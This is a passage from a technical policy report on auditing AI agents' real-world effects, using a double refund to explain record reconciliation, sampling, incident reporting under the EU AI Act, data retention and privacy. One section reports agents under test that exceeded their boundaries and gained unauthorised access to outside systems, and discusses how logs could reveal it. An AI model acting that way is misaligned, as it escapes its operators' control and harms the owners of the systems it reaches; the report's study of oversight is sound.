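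| A tool call but no payment | Someone refused the refund, the receipt is late, or the call ran in a test environment | The approval record, a later check, or the account the code used |
| A payment but no tool call | A member of staff issued the refund | An access token that names who acted |

A model provider cannot tell a refund made in a test environment from a real one, so comparing its tool calls with real payments would turn up many apparent failures that were only tests.

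Differences between clocks can also create false alarms. Dogru reports a case in which a three-second difference put a receipt outside the period under review, so it looked as though someone had bypassed the gateway. To prevent this, Dogru has the operator state how far the clocks may differ. If the operator has stated no limit and the only receipt for an item falls outside the period, the item stays undecided. The operator also writes the rules for excluding items, so an auditor should check, for example, that a rule meant to exclude staff refunds does not also exclude some of the agent's refunds.

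Matching by content is risky when the same action can legitimately happen twice. If the customer had returned two $80 items, two refunds with the same order number and amount would be correct. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that software that detects duplicates by content could block legitimate repeats. Call IDs avoid this problem, but only if the harness records them along with the amounts. *Auditable Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes recording that an action happened from recording enough to reconstruct it.

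Some mismatches remain unexplained. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual software, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record shows who sent the email.

### Checking a random sample

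A computer can match every refund, but some checks take a person's time, such as asking customers how much they received. An auditor may then check only a random sample. If a share *f* of actions has no record, each randomly chosen action has a probability of 1 − *f* of having one. The probability that a sample of *n* actions includes at least one without a record is therefore:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

An auditor who checks a sample of 300 actions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record if 1% of actions are unrecorded, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% are. Reaching 95% in the second case would take a sample of about 3,000. These figures assume that the full list of actions is much longer than the sample and that the auditor always recognises a missing record.

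Sampling is better at finding widespread problems than single mistakes. If one refund in 10,000 lacked a record, a sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including it.

The sample must come from a source that the integrator does not control. If the auditor chose 300 refunds from the retailer's own log, every one would have a record, even if the log left out many others. The auditor should choose payments from the payment service's list and look for them in the retailer's log. The retailer could still add missing entries once it knew which payments had been chosen, so the auditor should get the latest fingerprint of the log's hash chain before revealing them.

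Financial auditors already compare sources to find missing records. Zhao notes that an international auditing standard, ISA 315, distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that all the events that should have been recorded were. To test completeness, auditors start from independent sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace them into the company's books. For example, an auditor who suspects that a company has left out some of its debts can ask suppliers how much the company owes them and then look for those amounts in its accounts.

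### Estimating what every source missed

A payment service should have a complete list of its payments, but many other actions have no such list. For example, an agent might edit a file, overwrite it and then lose part of its log. Theodoro proposes estimating the number of unrecorded actions with *capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations.

Suppose an agent's logs contain 80 actions, the final state of the system shows evidence of 60, and 48 appear in both. The logs therefore contain 48 of the 60 actions visible in the final state, or 80%. If they also contain 80% of all actions, the agent took about 100 in total. The two sources together show 92 different actions, so about 8 would be missing from both.

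Theodoro tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that forwarded their logs. The method's 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing problems. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. A similar method that used only the two logs, without evidence from the final state, succeeded in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed records from both logs.

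Comparing sources also requires accurate matching. In simulations of agents doing infrastructure work, the range contained the true number about 95% of the time when Theodoro matched records by exact IDs, but only 40% of the time when matching them by what the action did.

The method also assumes that actions missing from the logs are as likely as any others to show up in the final state. In another simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show. The range then contained the true number less than 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning that the estimate was wrong.

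## Reporting effects and incidents to model providers and authorities

An auditor who compares the retailer's log with the payment service's receipts will find the second $80, but the model provider will not learn of it unless someone reports it. An *effect report* is a message to a model provider or an authority describing what an agent's action did.

An effect report is separate from the tool result. The harness writes the tool result within seconds so the model can continue. In the refund example, it did so before anyone knew that the timed-out request had gone through. Someone can write an effect report days later, after checking the payment service's records, and send it to people who can act on it.

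*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a reporting system with three parts: tools for collecting information and filing reports, filters that remove spurious reports, and ways to analyse and answer a large number of reports.

### A report on the double refund

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that an incident report include the exact model and system version, the tools involved and what they allow the agent to do, and activity logs with sensitive details removed. A much smaller report would be enough for the refund:

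| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | call_A |
| Intended effect | One refund of $80 on order 1047 |
| Actual effect | Two refunds of $80 |
| Reversibility | Uncertain; the retailer can ask the customer to return $80 |
| Evidence | The harness log, with both payment requests, and the payment service's records of both refunds |
| People affected | The retailer, which lost $80, and one customer, who received $80 too much |

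The model provider would use the identifier to find the original tool call, if it still had a copy, and compare it with the intended effect. Both are for one refund of $80, so the provider could rule out a mistake in the model's proposed call. Without the intended effect, the provider could see the call but couldn't tell whether it was correct.

The provider would then look for the cause. Ezell and colleagues group causes into *system factors*, such as training and the code around the model, *contextual factors*, such as a faulty tool or an unclear task, and *cognitive errors*, such as overlooking or misunderstanding information. The retailer's retry code is a system factor, the lost response is a contextual factor, and the model made no cognitive error. If many retailers reported the same fault, the provider could add a warning about retries to its documentation, which would probably prevent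 more double refunds than any change to the model.

Reports of larger incidents need more detail. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when an attacker has compromised an agent. They separate what the agent could do from what it did, so a report would list both the tools available to the agent and the tools it used. It would also record how much autonomy the agent was designed to have and how much it had in practice. If the retailer designed its agent to need approval for every refund, but a manager switched off approvals during a busy week, a report that described only the design would mislead the investigator.

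### Routine data, incident reports and complaints

Software, the integrator's staff or someone outside the company can each start a report:

| Form | Sender | Trigger | Would it reveal the double refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine outcome data | The harness | Every action, or a random sample | Yes, if the code checks the total refunded |
| Incident report | The integrator's staff | Someone notices a problem and decides to report it | Only if the retailer finds the second payment and has a reason to report it |
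| Complaint | A service, a customer or another third party | Someone believes an agent has done harm | Probably not, because the customer gained $80 |

For routine data, the retailer's code could wait a day, query the payment service for the total refunded on the order, and send the model provider the call ID (call_A), the proposed refund ($80), and the total refunded ($160). It would not need to send the customer's name. The report would not depend on anyone noticing the mistake, but staff refunds on the same order would cause false alarms.

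Routine data also includes the actions that went well, so the provider can calculate how often actions go wrong. Incident reports alone don't give that rate, since five reports of double refunds could come from a thousand refunds or ten million. But the code measures only what someone thought to measure, so a check on refund totals would not reveal that the agent had refunded the wrong customer.

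An incident report can explain what happened, which routine data usually cannot, but the explanation is useful only if it is specific. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. A coarse classification could put both under "collision" and hide the difference. Similarly, "duplicate payment" could mean that the harness retried a request or that the model issued it twice, and only the second is a fault in the model.

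Public databases rarely have detailed records of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor take their incidents from news articles, and Ezell and colleagues found that their data lacks activity logs, system details and information about tools.

Whether anyone complains depends on who is harmed. If the retailer's agent had charged the customer twice, the customer would probably have complained as soon as they saw their bank statement. Complaints are most useful when an agent harms people outside the company that runs it, such as by sending them unwanted emails, because the company may not notice. The person complaining may not know that an agent was involved, let alone which model it used, so an agent identifier would help.

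*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that agents could report incidents involving other agents, since they may take part in many interactions. Agents could produce many reports with little effort, including false ones, so the proposal includes filters. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company with a duty to report so that its report reveals confidential information. They recommend fixed categories instead of free text, broad enough that a rare combination does not identify the company.

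### Deciding what counts as an incident

Many reporting schemes in computer security would exclude the double refund. In its comments to the US government, Anthropic noted that NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events "without lawful authority" that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. An agent can cause harm that falls outside that definition. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wants an agent to delete the emails that one person sent last month. The agent instead deletes all emails from last month and all emails that person ever sent. It has permission to delete emails, and no attacker is involved.

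Anthropic asked NIST to develop terms for such failures and to help companies share data on security incidents. Shared terms would make reports easier to compare, but Anthropic concedes that whether an action is a failure often depends on what the user meant.

A scheme can instead require reports only when harm occurs, as the EU's AI Act does. This could cover the deleted emails if the harm were serious enough, but it would not cover an attacker who had taken control of an agent without yet harming anyone. Pustozerova and colleagues criticise the EU's rules for this gap. The double refund would fall outside both kinds of scheme, because the retailer had authorised the agent to issue refunds and the loss was only $80.

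### What model providers accept and keep

Some model providers can already connect a report to a conversation. According to Ezell and colleagues, people who sent feedback to OpenAI in 2025 could include a conversation ID, which let OpenAI find the relevant logs. The logs record what the model wrote, but the sender still has to describe what happened afterwards.

The provider also needs to have kept the conversation. Under its terms in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, and for longer if the law required it. For approved customers, both companies also offered agreements to store nothing by default. If the retailer found the second refund in its quarterly accounts, the provider might no longer have a record of call_A.

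Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a standard period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. They want developers to record a tool's state before, during and after each use. A model provider could do this for a browser it hosts, but it would have to ask the retailer for the state of the retailer's refund tool.

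### Who has to report under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a *provider* as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, so a provider is not always a model provider. A *deployer* is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes.

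Suppose a software company builds a recruitment agent on another company's model and sells it to a hotel chain. The software company is the provider of the AI system, and the hotel chain is its deployer. The company that runs the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose model and has separate duties.

Recruitment is one of the uses that the Act classes as *high-risk*. These are the main duties that would apply to the agent:

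| Duty | Who has it | Who receives the report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Software company | – | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Software company and hotel chain, for logs they control | – | 2 December 2027 |
| Report a serious incident after using the agent (Article 26) | Hotel chain | Software company first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | 2 December 2027 |
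| Report a serious incident to the authorities (Article 73) | Software company | National market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Track and report serious incidents involving the most capable models (Article 55) | Model provider | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment that postponed the first three duties. Those duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices. The amendment left Article 73's start date unchanged but postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 73 therefore seems to have little practical effect until those rules apply.

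Older agents may remain exempt from these duties for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system after release. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not specify log fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation to other agents. They also warn that keeping logs for six months may not be long enough if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

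A *serious incident* is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm, which Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* lists:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not require anyone to report lesser "incidents", as the European Commission (2025) confirmed in draft guidance. These rules would not cover the retailer's refund agent anyway, because handling shop refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

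Now suppose it is 2028 and the hotel chain discovers that the recruitment agent has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity. This could breach EU law on discrimination, so it could be a serious incident. The reports would travel as follows:

1. The hotel chain must immediately tell the software company, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that if the hotel chain cannot reach the software company, the rules in Article 73 apply to the hotel chain instead.
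2. The software company must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the agent caused the incident or probably did. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the limit is 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or certain widespread breaches of the law. The company can send an incomplete report first.
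3. The software company must investigate and correct the problem. Before it changes the agent in a way that might affect later investigation of the cause, it must tell the authority.
4. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and immediately notify the Commission.

None of these steps requires anyone to tell the model provider. The Act does require a written agreement between the software company and its model provider, but it covers the information and help the software company needs to comply with the law. The two companies could add a clause under which incident reports also go to the model provider.

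If one company develops both the model and the agent, it is the provider of both, so the hotel chain's report would go straight to it. In most such cases, the company would report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

### The model provider's own duty

Providers of general-purpose models that pose a *systemic risk*, mainly the most capable models, have to look for incidents themselves. Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires them to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Recital 115* includes incidents caused by the use of a model, so the requirement could cover the recruitment agent.

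The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes how model providers can meet this duty. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give downstream developers, users and third parties clear ways to report incidents. Signatories must submit their own report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

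The Code therefore gives the software company somewhere to send a report but does not require it to send one. If neither the software company nor the hotel chain sends a report, the model provider may have to rely on a newspaper or a complaint from a rejected applicant to learn what happened.

Even a well-informed provider may struggle to complete its report, which under the Code should cover the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's concern that the necessary information is often scattered and easily lost by the time a provider learns of an incident. For the recruitment agent, much of this information would be in the hotel chain's logs.

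California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also places a reporting duty directly on model developers. Companies that train the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so neither the double refund nor the recruitment agent would qualify.

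### When models under test reached real systems

Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. They argue that such cases show the need for systematic descriptions of agents.

Suppose a company tests an agent on what it believes is a closed network, but the agent's machine can reach the internet. The harness log might contain only the agent's commands and their output, and a reader who thought the network was closed could mistake both for part of the test. Records of network connections would show that the agent had contacted a real address. The outside system's logs would be the best evidence of what the agent did there, but the system's owner might not be able to tell from them that the intruder was an AI model being tested.

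These records could show what the agent did but not always why. To find out why, an investigator may need to run the same scenario again, perhaps with one detail changed. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to prepare secure ways for investigators to use the model version and runtime environment involved in the incident.

### How much goes unreported in other fields

Aviation has long collected reports of accidents and near misses. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend the EU's aviation reporting rules as a model for AI. They combine mandatory and voluntary reports, with identifying details removed, and follow a principle called *just culture*, under which people who report honest mistakes do not normally face punishment. Such protection would address part of the fear of liability that might keep an integrator from reporting.

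Aviation investigators also look beyond the immediate mistake. Ezell and colleagues describe a system that classifies causes at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organisation as a whole. In the refund case, an investigator would start with the retry code, then ask why nobody had checked it against the payment service's instructions.

Reporting can be very incomplete even in an established scheme, such as the one for drug side effects in medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of side effects that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and it was 85% in studies of particular serious or severe reactions.

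These figures may not carry over to AI agents. A doctor often cannot be sure that a drug caused a symptom, while the retailer can be fairly sure from a payment record that a customer received $160. But a doctor has a professional reason to report a dangerous drug, which the retailer lacks.

If agent incidents went unreported at the 94% rate, a provider that received 60 reports would be missing about 940 others. It also could not tell whether a fall in reports meant that agents had become safer or that integrators had stopped reporting. Routine outcome data from even a few integrators would help. If that data showed 200 double refunds and the same integrators had reported only 20 of them, the provider would know it was hearing about roughly one in ten.

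## Customer privacy and access to the records

Routine outcome data could reveal unreported double refunds, but it would also describe people's payments, prescriptions and business plans. Those people may not want the model provider to have it.

### What effect data adds to a prompt

Effect data shows what happened after a prompt, often including details that the prompt left out. If a patient tells a pharmacy's agent to "reorder my usual tablets", the prompt does not name the drug, but the order records would include the drug, dose, delivery address and insurer's payment. Effect data can also expose trade secrets. For example, the list of companies whose accounts a bank's agent downloads could reveal a planned takeover.

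Some of this data is about people who have not accepted the model provider's terms, such as those who receive an agent's email and may not know that an AI model wrote it. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many human activities, information about the agents might amount to information about their users.

Many companies must also follow strict rules about who can read their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples of such data. Any of these could appear in an agent's tool results.

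### What model providers keep

Anthropic and OpenAI keep API prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default, unless the customer has a *zero data retention* agreement, under which they store nothing. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which it lists in *Covered Models*. It argued that some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests.

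*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the requirement prevented financial, healthcare and legal firms from adopting the models it covered, and led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related conversations while the customer keeps the content. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system entered public beta in November.

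These were the main terms in late 2026, based on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and the developer documentation of OpenAI:

| Arrangement | What the model provider keeps | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard | Prompts and responses for up to 30 days | Up to two years if its safety systems flag them |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and responses for at least 30 days | Eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention |
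| Anthropic, older zero-retention agreements | No prompts or responses | Same exception for flagged content; excludes the most capable models unless Anthropic agrees |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with zero retention | No prompts or responses; the monitoring data goes to the customer's own storage | Excludes some features, such as hosted code execution |
| OpenAI, standard | Prompts and responses for up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
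| OpenAI, zero retention | No prompts or responses | Needs approval; OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The category and severity of any alert | The customer must provide storage; same exception for images |

Providers can keep some data even under "zero" retention. Anthropic, for example, still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag, and let staff read it, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

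Zero retention rules out any proposal that relies on the provider's copy of a conversation. If the retailer reported that call_A had led to two refunds, the provider would have no copy to check the report against. An auditor would also lose one of the few records that the retailer could not edit. Customer-controlled storage preserves the conversation but leaves it with the company that the auditor may be investigating.

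The provider could keep only a hash, or fingerprint, of each conversation and check the retailer's copy against it later. As a small precedent, Anthropic briefly keeps hashes under zero retention to help customers diagnose cache problems.

Zero retention also conflicts with some provider-hosted tools. Anthropic's zero-retention agreements can cover tools that run in the customer's own environment, but they exclude its code execution tool because that tool can keep data for up to 30 days. A customer that wants zero retention therefore has to avoid some of the tools that Anthropic could observe best.

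Agent identifiers, service receipts and real-time checks can all work without the provider storing conversations. Customers can choose different retention terms for different agents. Anthropic allows an organisation with zero retention to turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, and OpenAI has similar settings for projects. A retailer, for example, could let the provider keep its refund agent's conversations but not those of an agent that handles staff sickness records.

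The new monitoring systems look for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, not for ordinary failures like the double refund.

Customers objected strongly when the provider wanted only prompts and responses, so many would probably resist sending effect data as well. They could also use open models instead. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are looking to these models to guarantee control of their data. If a company runs an open model on its own computers, no model provider sees even the tool calls.

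### Keeping evidence under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to delete or anonymise it when they no longer need it. But they must also be able to show that they followed the rules, and the AI Act will require some of them to keep logs for months.

These demands are easiest to reconcile when the type of failure is known. To find double refunds, the retailer needs call IDs, idempotency keys, amounts and times, but not the conversation in which a shopper explained that the shoes hurt because of a medical condition. But nobody can list in advance the evidence that an unfamiliar failure will require. If the agent had refunded the wrong person, the shopper's name might be essential. The retailer could keep everything in case it became useful, but the GDPR is meant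 to prevent that kind of open-ended collection.

The law also limits what a model provider can do with effect data. Anthropic describes itself as the *data processor* for its API, meaning it handles personal data on its customers' behalf. If it used shoppers' payment records to improve its own models, it would be pursuing its own purpose and would need its own legal basis. Sending it only anonymous statistics would largely avoid this problem.

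Transparency logs conflict with the GDPR's right to erasure, which has exceptions such as legal claims, because they are designed so that nobody can remove an entry without detection. Figuera notes that an owner who loses their private key can never decrypt their past receipts. The retailer could therefore destroy its key to make a receipt unreadable, but it would lose every other receipt encrypted to the same key. Using a separate key for each shopper would solve this but would require managing many more keys and access tokens. It is also debatable whether making data unreadable counts as erasing it.

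### Summaries instead of records

A provider that wants to find common failures may not need individual records. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models through summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains the main stages:

1. An AI model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters and summarises each one.
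3. It removes clusters with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
4. Another AI model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

*Clio* acknowledges that personal details can still get through if several stages make the same mistake. A summary can also reveal something sensitive about a whole group, such as the patients of one small clinic, without naming anyone. A minimum of 50 conversations offers little protection if an attacker wrote 49 of them. *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from summaries like these.

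In the refund case, a summary might show that many agents help shoppers return items. It would not include the extra $80, because that amount does not appear in the conversation. If retailers added the total refunded to each record, a summary could show that timeouts often led to double refunds, but it still would not identify this one.

### Adding noise to counts

Even an exact count can reveal something about one person. Suppose the retailer's reported total of double refunds rises from 12 on Monday to 13 on Tuesday, and only one shopper received a refund in between. Anyone who knows this can work out that the shopper was refunded twice.

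*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. The limit depends on a number called epsilon (ε), and a smaller epsilon gives more privacy. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has this scale:

*noise scale = sensitivity ÷ ε*

The *sensitivity* is the most that one person can change the count. If the retailer counts each shopper at most once, the sensitivity is 1. With an epsilon of 0.5, the noise scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Including or leaving out one shopper then changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.65 (*e* to the power of 0.5).

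With a scale of 2, the noise is between −6 and +6 about 95% of the time. That hardly matters for a count of 3,000 double refunds, but it makes a count of 3 almost useless. The provider can reduce this problem by adding up the counts from many retailers. If 1,000 retailers have 3,000 double refunds between them and each adds its own noise, the provider's total will usually be within about 175, or 6%, of the true number.

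Noise protects people less well if the retailer keeps publishing the same count with new noise, because the average of 100 versions would typically differ from the true count by only about 0.3. The retailer should therefore publish each count once or divide a fixed total epsilon between its reports. The method protects shoppers but not the retailer, since a count of about 3,000 double refunds would still reveal a lot about its business.

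### Hashes that an outsider can guess

Many receipts contain hashes instead of the underlying data. A hash function can't be run backwards, but someone can still guess an input, calculate its hash and check whether it matches.

If a receipt contained a hash of only the refund amount, a laptop could try all 100,000 possible amounts between one cent and $1,000 in less than a second. Including a four-digit order number would raise the number of combinations to about 900 million, which would take a minute and a half to try at ten million guesses a second. A hash of a patient's diagnosis code also gives almost no protection, because the US version of a standard list of diagnoses has only roughly 70,000 codes.

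The retailer can prevent guessing by adding a long random value to the input before hashing it. It would give this value only to an auditor authorized to check the record. But if the retailer lost the value or refused to share it, the auditor could not use the hash.

### What encryption still reveals

Sello encrypts its hashes, but each receipt has a readable header that identifies the service and contains a reference to the access token. The log also records when each receipt arrived. An outsider could therefore see that the same token was used twice at the payment service within about ten seconds, but not that each refund was for $80. For a patient's agent, the header could name a clinic, and that name could be the most sensitive part of the record.

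The token reference also lets people link receipts from different services. Anyone who has the token can search for its receipts, as the owner does. Figuera requires tokens to contain at least 128 bits of unpredictable data so that outsiders cannot guess them, but each service receives the token when the agent uses it there. If a patient's agent used one token at a pharmacy and an airline, the airline could discover the pharmacy visits. Using a separate token for each service would prevent this.

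Figuera also suggests *private information retrieval*, which lets an owner search a log without revealing the search to the log's operator. This would be expensive, and anyone who downloaded the log could still read the headers.

### Encrypting receipts to a regulator or model provider

Figuera has only sketched an extension of Sello that would also encrypt each receipt for a regulator. Usually, the service would do this by encrypting the receipt once with a random key, then encrypting a copy of that key for each reader. The regulator could then read the retailer's receipts during an audit without the retailer's help.

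Publishing receipts in a public log, encrypted so that only the regulator's private key can open them, would remove the retailer's power to withhold them. But anyone who stole that key could download the log and read years of receipts from every agent under that regulator. The regulator could limit the damage by changing keys regularly and destroying old ones once it no longer needed them. It would still need records from the retailer or payment service to learn what the hashes in the receipts represented.

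The payment service could add the model provider as another reader in the same way. If each receipt included the call ID, the provider would find two successful refunds for call_A. It could check the amount against the hash of the request only if it knew exactly what the retailer's code had sent.

But the provider would also learn which services each agent contacted, when and with what result. Across thousands of integrators, this would be a detailed record of people's purchases, appointments and work. It would also undermine the purpose of a zero-retention agreement. The provider would learn more about this error, while receiving much less other data, from a separate message containing only the call ID and the total refunded.

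### Limiting detail and quantity

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting access to records by granularity (the amount of detail) and by quantity. Depending on the granularity allowed, a reader could receive aggregated statistics only, individual records without identities, or records that identify people. Depending on the quantity allowed, a reader could have access to every record, only those that match an approved search, or only specific records they have a compelling reason to request. Each reader should get the minimum needed for a legitimate purpose.

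The model provider could receive monthly counts of double refunds from every retailer. If the counts rose sharply, it could request a sample of records without names. An auditor investigating a complaint could see the customer's name, order details and payments, but only for the order in question. Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent adjudicator could approve requests to identify people.

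Removing names may not be enough to protect a customer's privacy, because someone who knows that a friend received two $80 refunds at 14:02 could recognise the friend's record. Approved searches can also reveal too much if someone combines their results.

Chan and colleagues are also concerned about who would control these records. Agents may be easier to monitor than people because much of their activity passes through a few companies. Governments or deployers could abuse that monitoring to watch people's private lives. Cloud companies could do the same if they had to monitor agents running on their computers. A handful of these companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would be close to monitoring much of society.

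Visibility requirements could also strengthen the largest AI companies. If useful services accepted only agents from certified deployers, people might have to use a certified deployer even if it kept excessive logs. Chan and colleagues suggest applying such requirements only to high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and giving business uses priority over personal ones. They also want companies to be more open about government requests for data.

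### Who should hold the records

The best argument for giving effect data to the model provider is that the provider can use it to change the model or warn every integrator about a fault. The provider also receives the tool calls already, so it needs only the outcomes.

A model provider has an interest in who is blamed for an agent's mistake. If an agent paid twice, the provider would prefer to blame the retailer's code. The provider may also sell products that compete with its customers', and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes growing fears about intellectual property. Providers can usually improve their models with statistics rather than full customer records.

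An independent auditor would have less reason to favour either company. But an auditor paid by the retailer might not be very independent, and one that held everyone's records would be another target for thieves. Anthropic found that its customers were reluctant even to add another trusted data vendor, because they had to notify their own customers and update contracts. It would be better for the auditor to request records when needed than to store them all.

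A *data trust* would let users, or representatives accountable to them, decide how others could use the data. It could approve a count of double refunds but refuse to let a provider use shoppers' conversations for training. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts only briefly, and difficult questions remain, such as who would represent someone who had only received an agent's email. A trust that took weeks to approve a request would also be of little use in an emergency.

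Alternatively, the provider's software could compare tool calls with payments inside the retailer's own cloud account and send back only the type of error. Tetali, who works at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and remote attestation can support safety monitoring without routine human access, but lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. The retailer would also have to give the software accurate payment records.

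The strongest case is for dividing access. Model providers would receive statistics and small error reports, while auditors could request identifiable records for particular cases. Providers would get enough information to improve their models, and no company would need a central archive of what everyone's agents had done.

### Finding the second refund at the least cost to the shopper

The options differ greatly in how much they would reveal about the shopper and whether they would expose the extra $80:

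| Option | What others would learn about the shopper | Would it reveal the second refund? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps conversations for 30 days | Everything in the conversation | No |
| Summaries of conversations | Very little, if the filters work | No |
| Noisy counts of double refunds | Almost nothing | Only as part of a total |
| Sello receipts for the retailer | Nothing directly, though anyone could see the agent's contact with the payment service | Yes, to the retailer |
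| Sello receipts for the provider as well | The time and result of each refund | Yes, if they include the call ID |
| The retailer checks the total refunded on the order | Nothing new | Yes, to the retailer |
| The retailer reports the error to the provider | The call ID and two amounts | Yes, to the provider |
| An auditor requests the records of the order | The shopper's name, order and payments | Yes, to the auditor |

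The retailer's own check intrudes least on the shopper's privacy because it gives nobody new information about them. The retailer already knows about the order, and the payment service already knows about both payments. If the retailer then reported the call ID and both amounts, a provider bound by a zero-retention agreement would have to accept the proposed $80 without verifying it. The check also depends entirely on the retailer, which can skip it or withhold the result.

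## Costs and incentives for integrators and services

Whether the retailer checks its refunds and reports its errors depends on what it would gain and lose. The payment service and the model provider have their own reasons to help or refuse.

### Who pays and who benefits

Integrators would do most of the work. The retailer would have to write the code for the check, pass call IDs to the payment service, store its logs securely and have someone investigate mismatches. It would also be creating evidence that could be used against it. A log entry showing a retry with a new idempotency key would help an engineer fix the code, but it would also help a customer who sued over being charged twice.

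The retailer may recover each $80 that it finds early, but this benefit comes from checking its own records. Sending a report to the model provider adds little for the retailer, because the report most helps other retailers, who might receive a warning about retries. Integrators are therefore likely to keep better records than they share.

The payment service has even less to gain from signing receipts, because it already knows that it made two payments. Creating a receipt takes almost no computing, but the service has to maintain the software, protect the signing key and answer customers whose receipts don't match their logs. If the service made a mistake, customers could use its signed receipts against it.

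A model provider could use effect reports to improve its model, but it might lose customers to a competitor that doesn't ask for them. Reports also give the provider knowledge that can make it liable. Suppose 50 retailers report that the model sometimes refunds the wrong customer when two customers share a surname. If the provider does nothing and a 51st retailer loses money because of the same fault, that retailer can argue that the provider knew about it. The provider may therefore be safer not asking for reports, unless the law requires it to look for such faults, as the EU's AI Act does for serious incidents involving the most capable models.

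### When an integrator would comply

An integrator that cares only about money will keep and share the records if:

*b + pL > c + d*

- *b* is the benefit it gets from complying;
- *p* is the chance that someone penalises it for refusing;
- *L* is the size of that penalty;
- *c* is the cost of making and sharing the records;
- *d* is the expected loss from disclosure, such as lawsuits that rely on the records.

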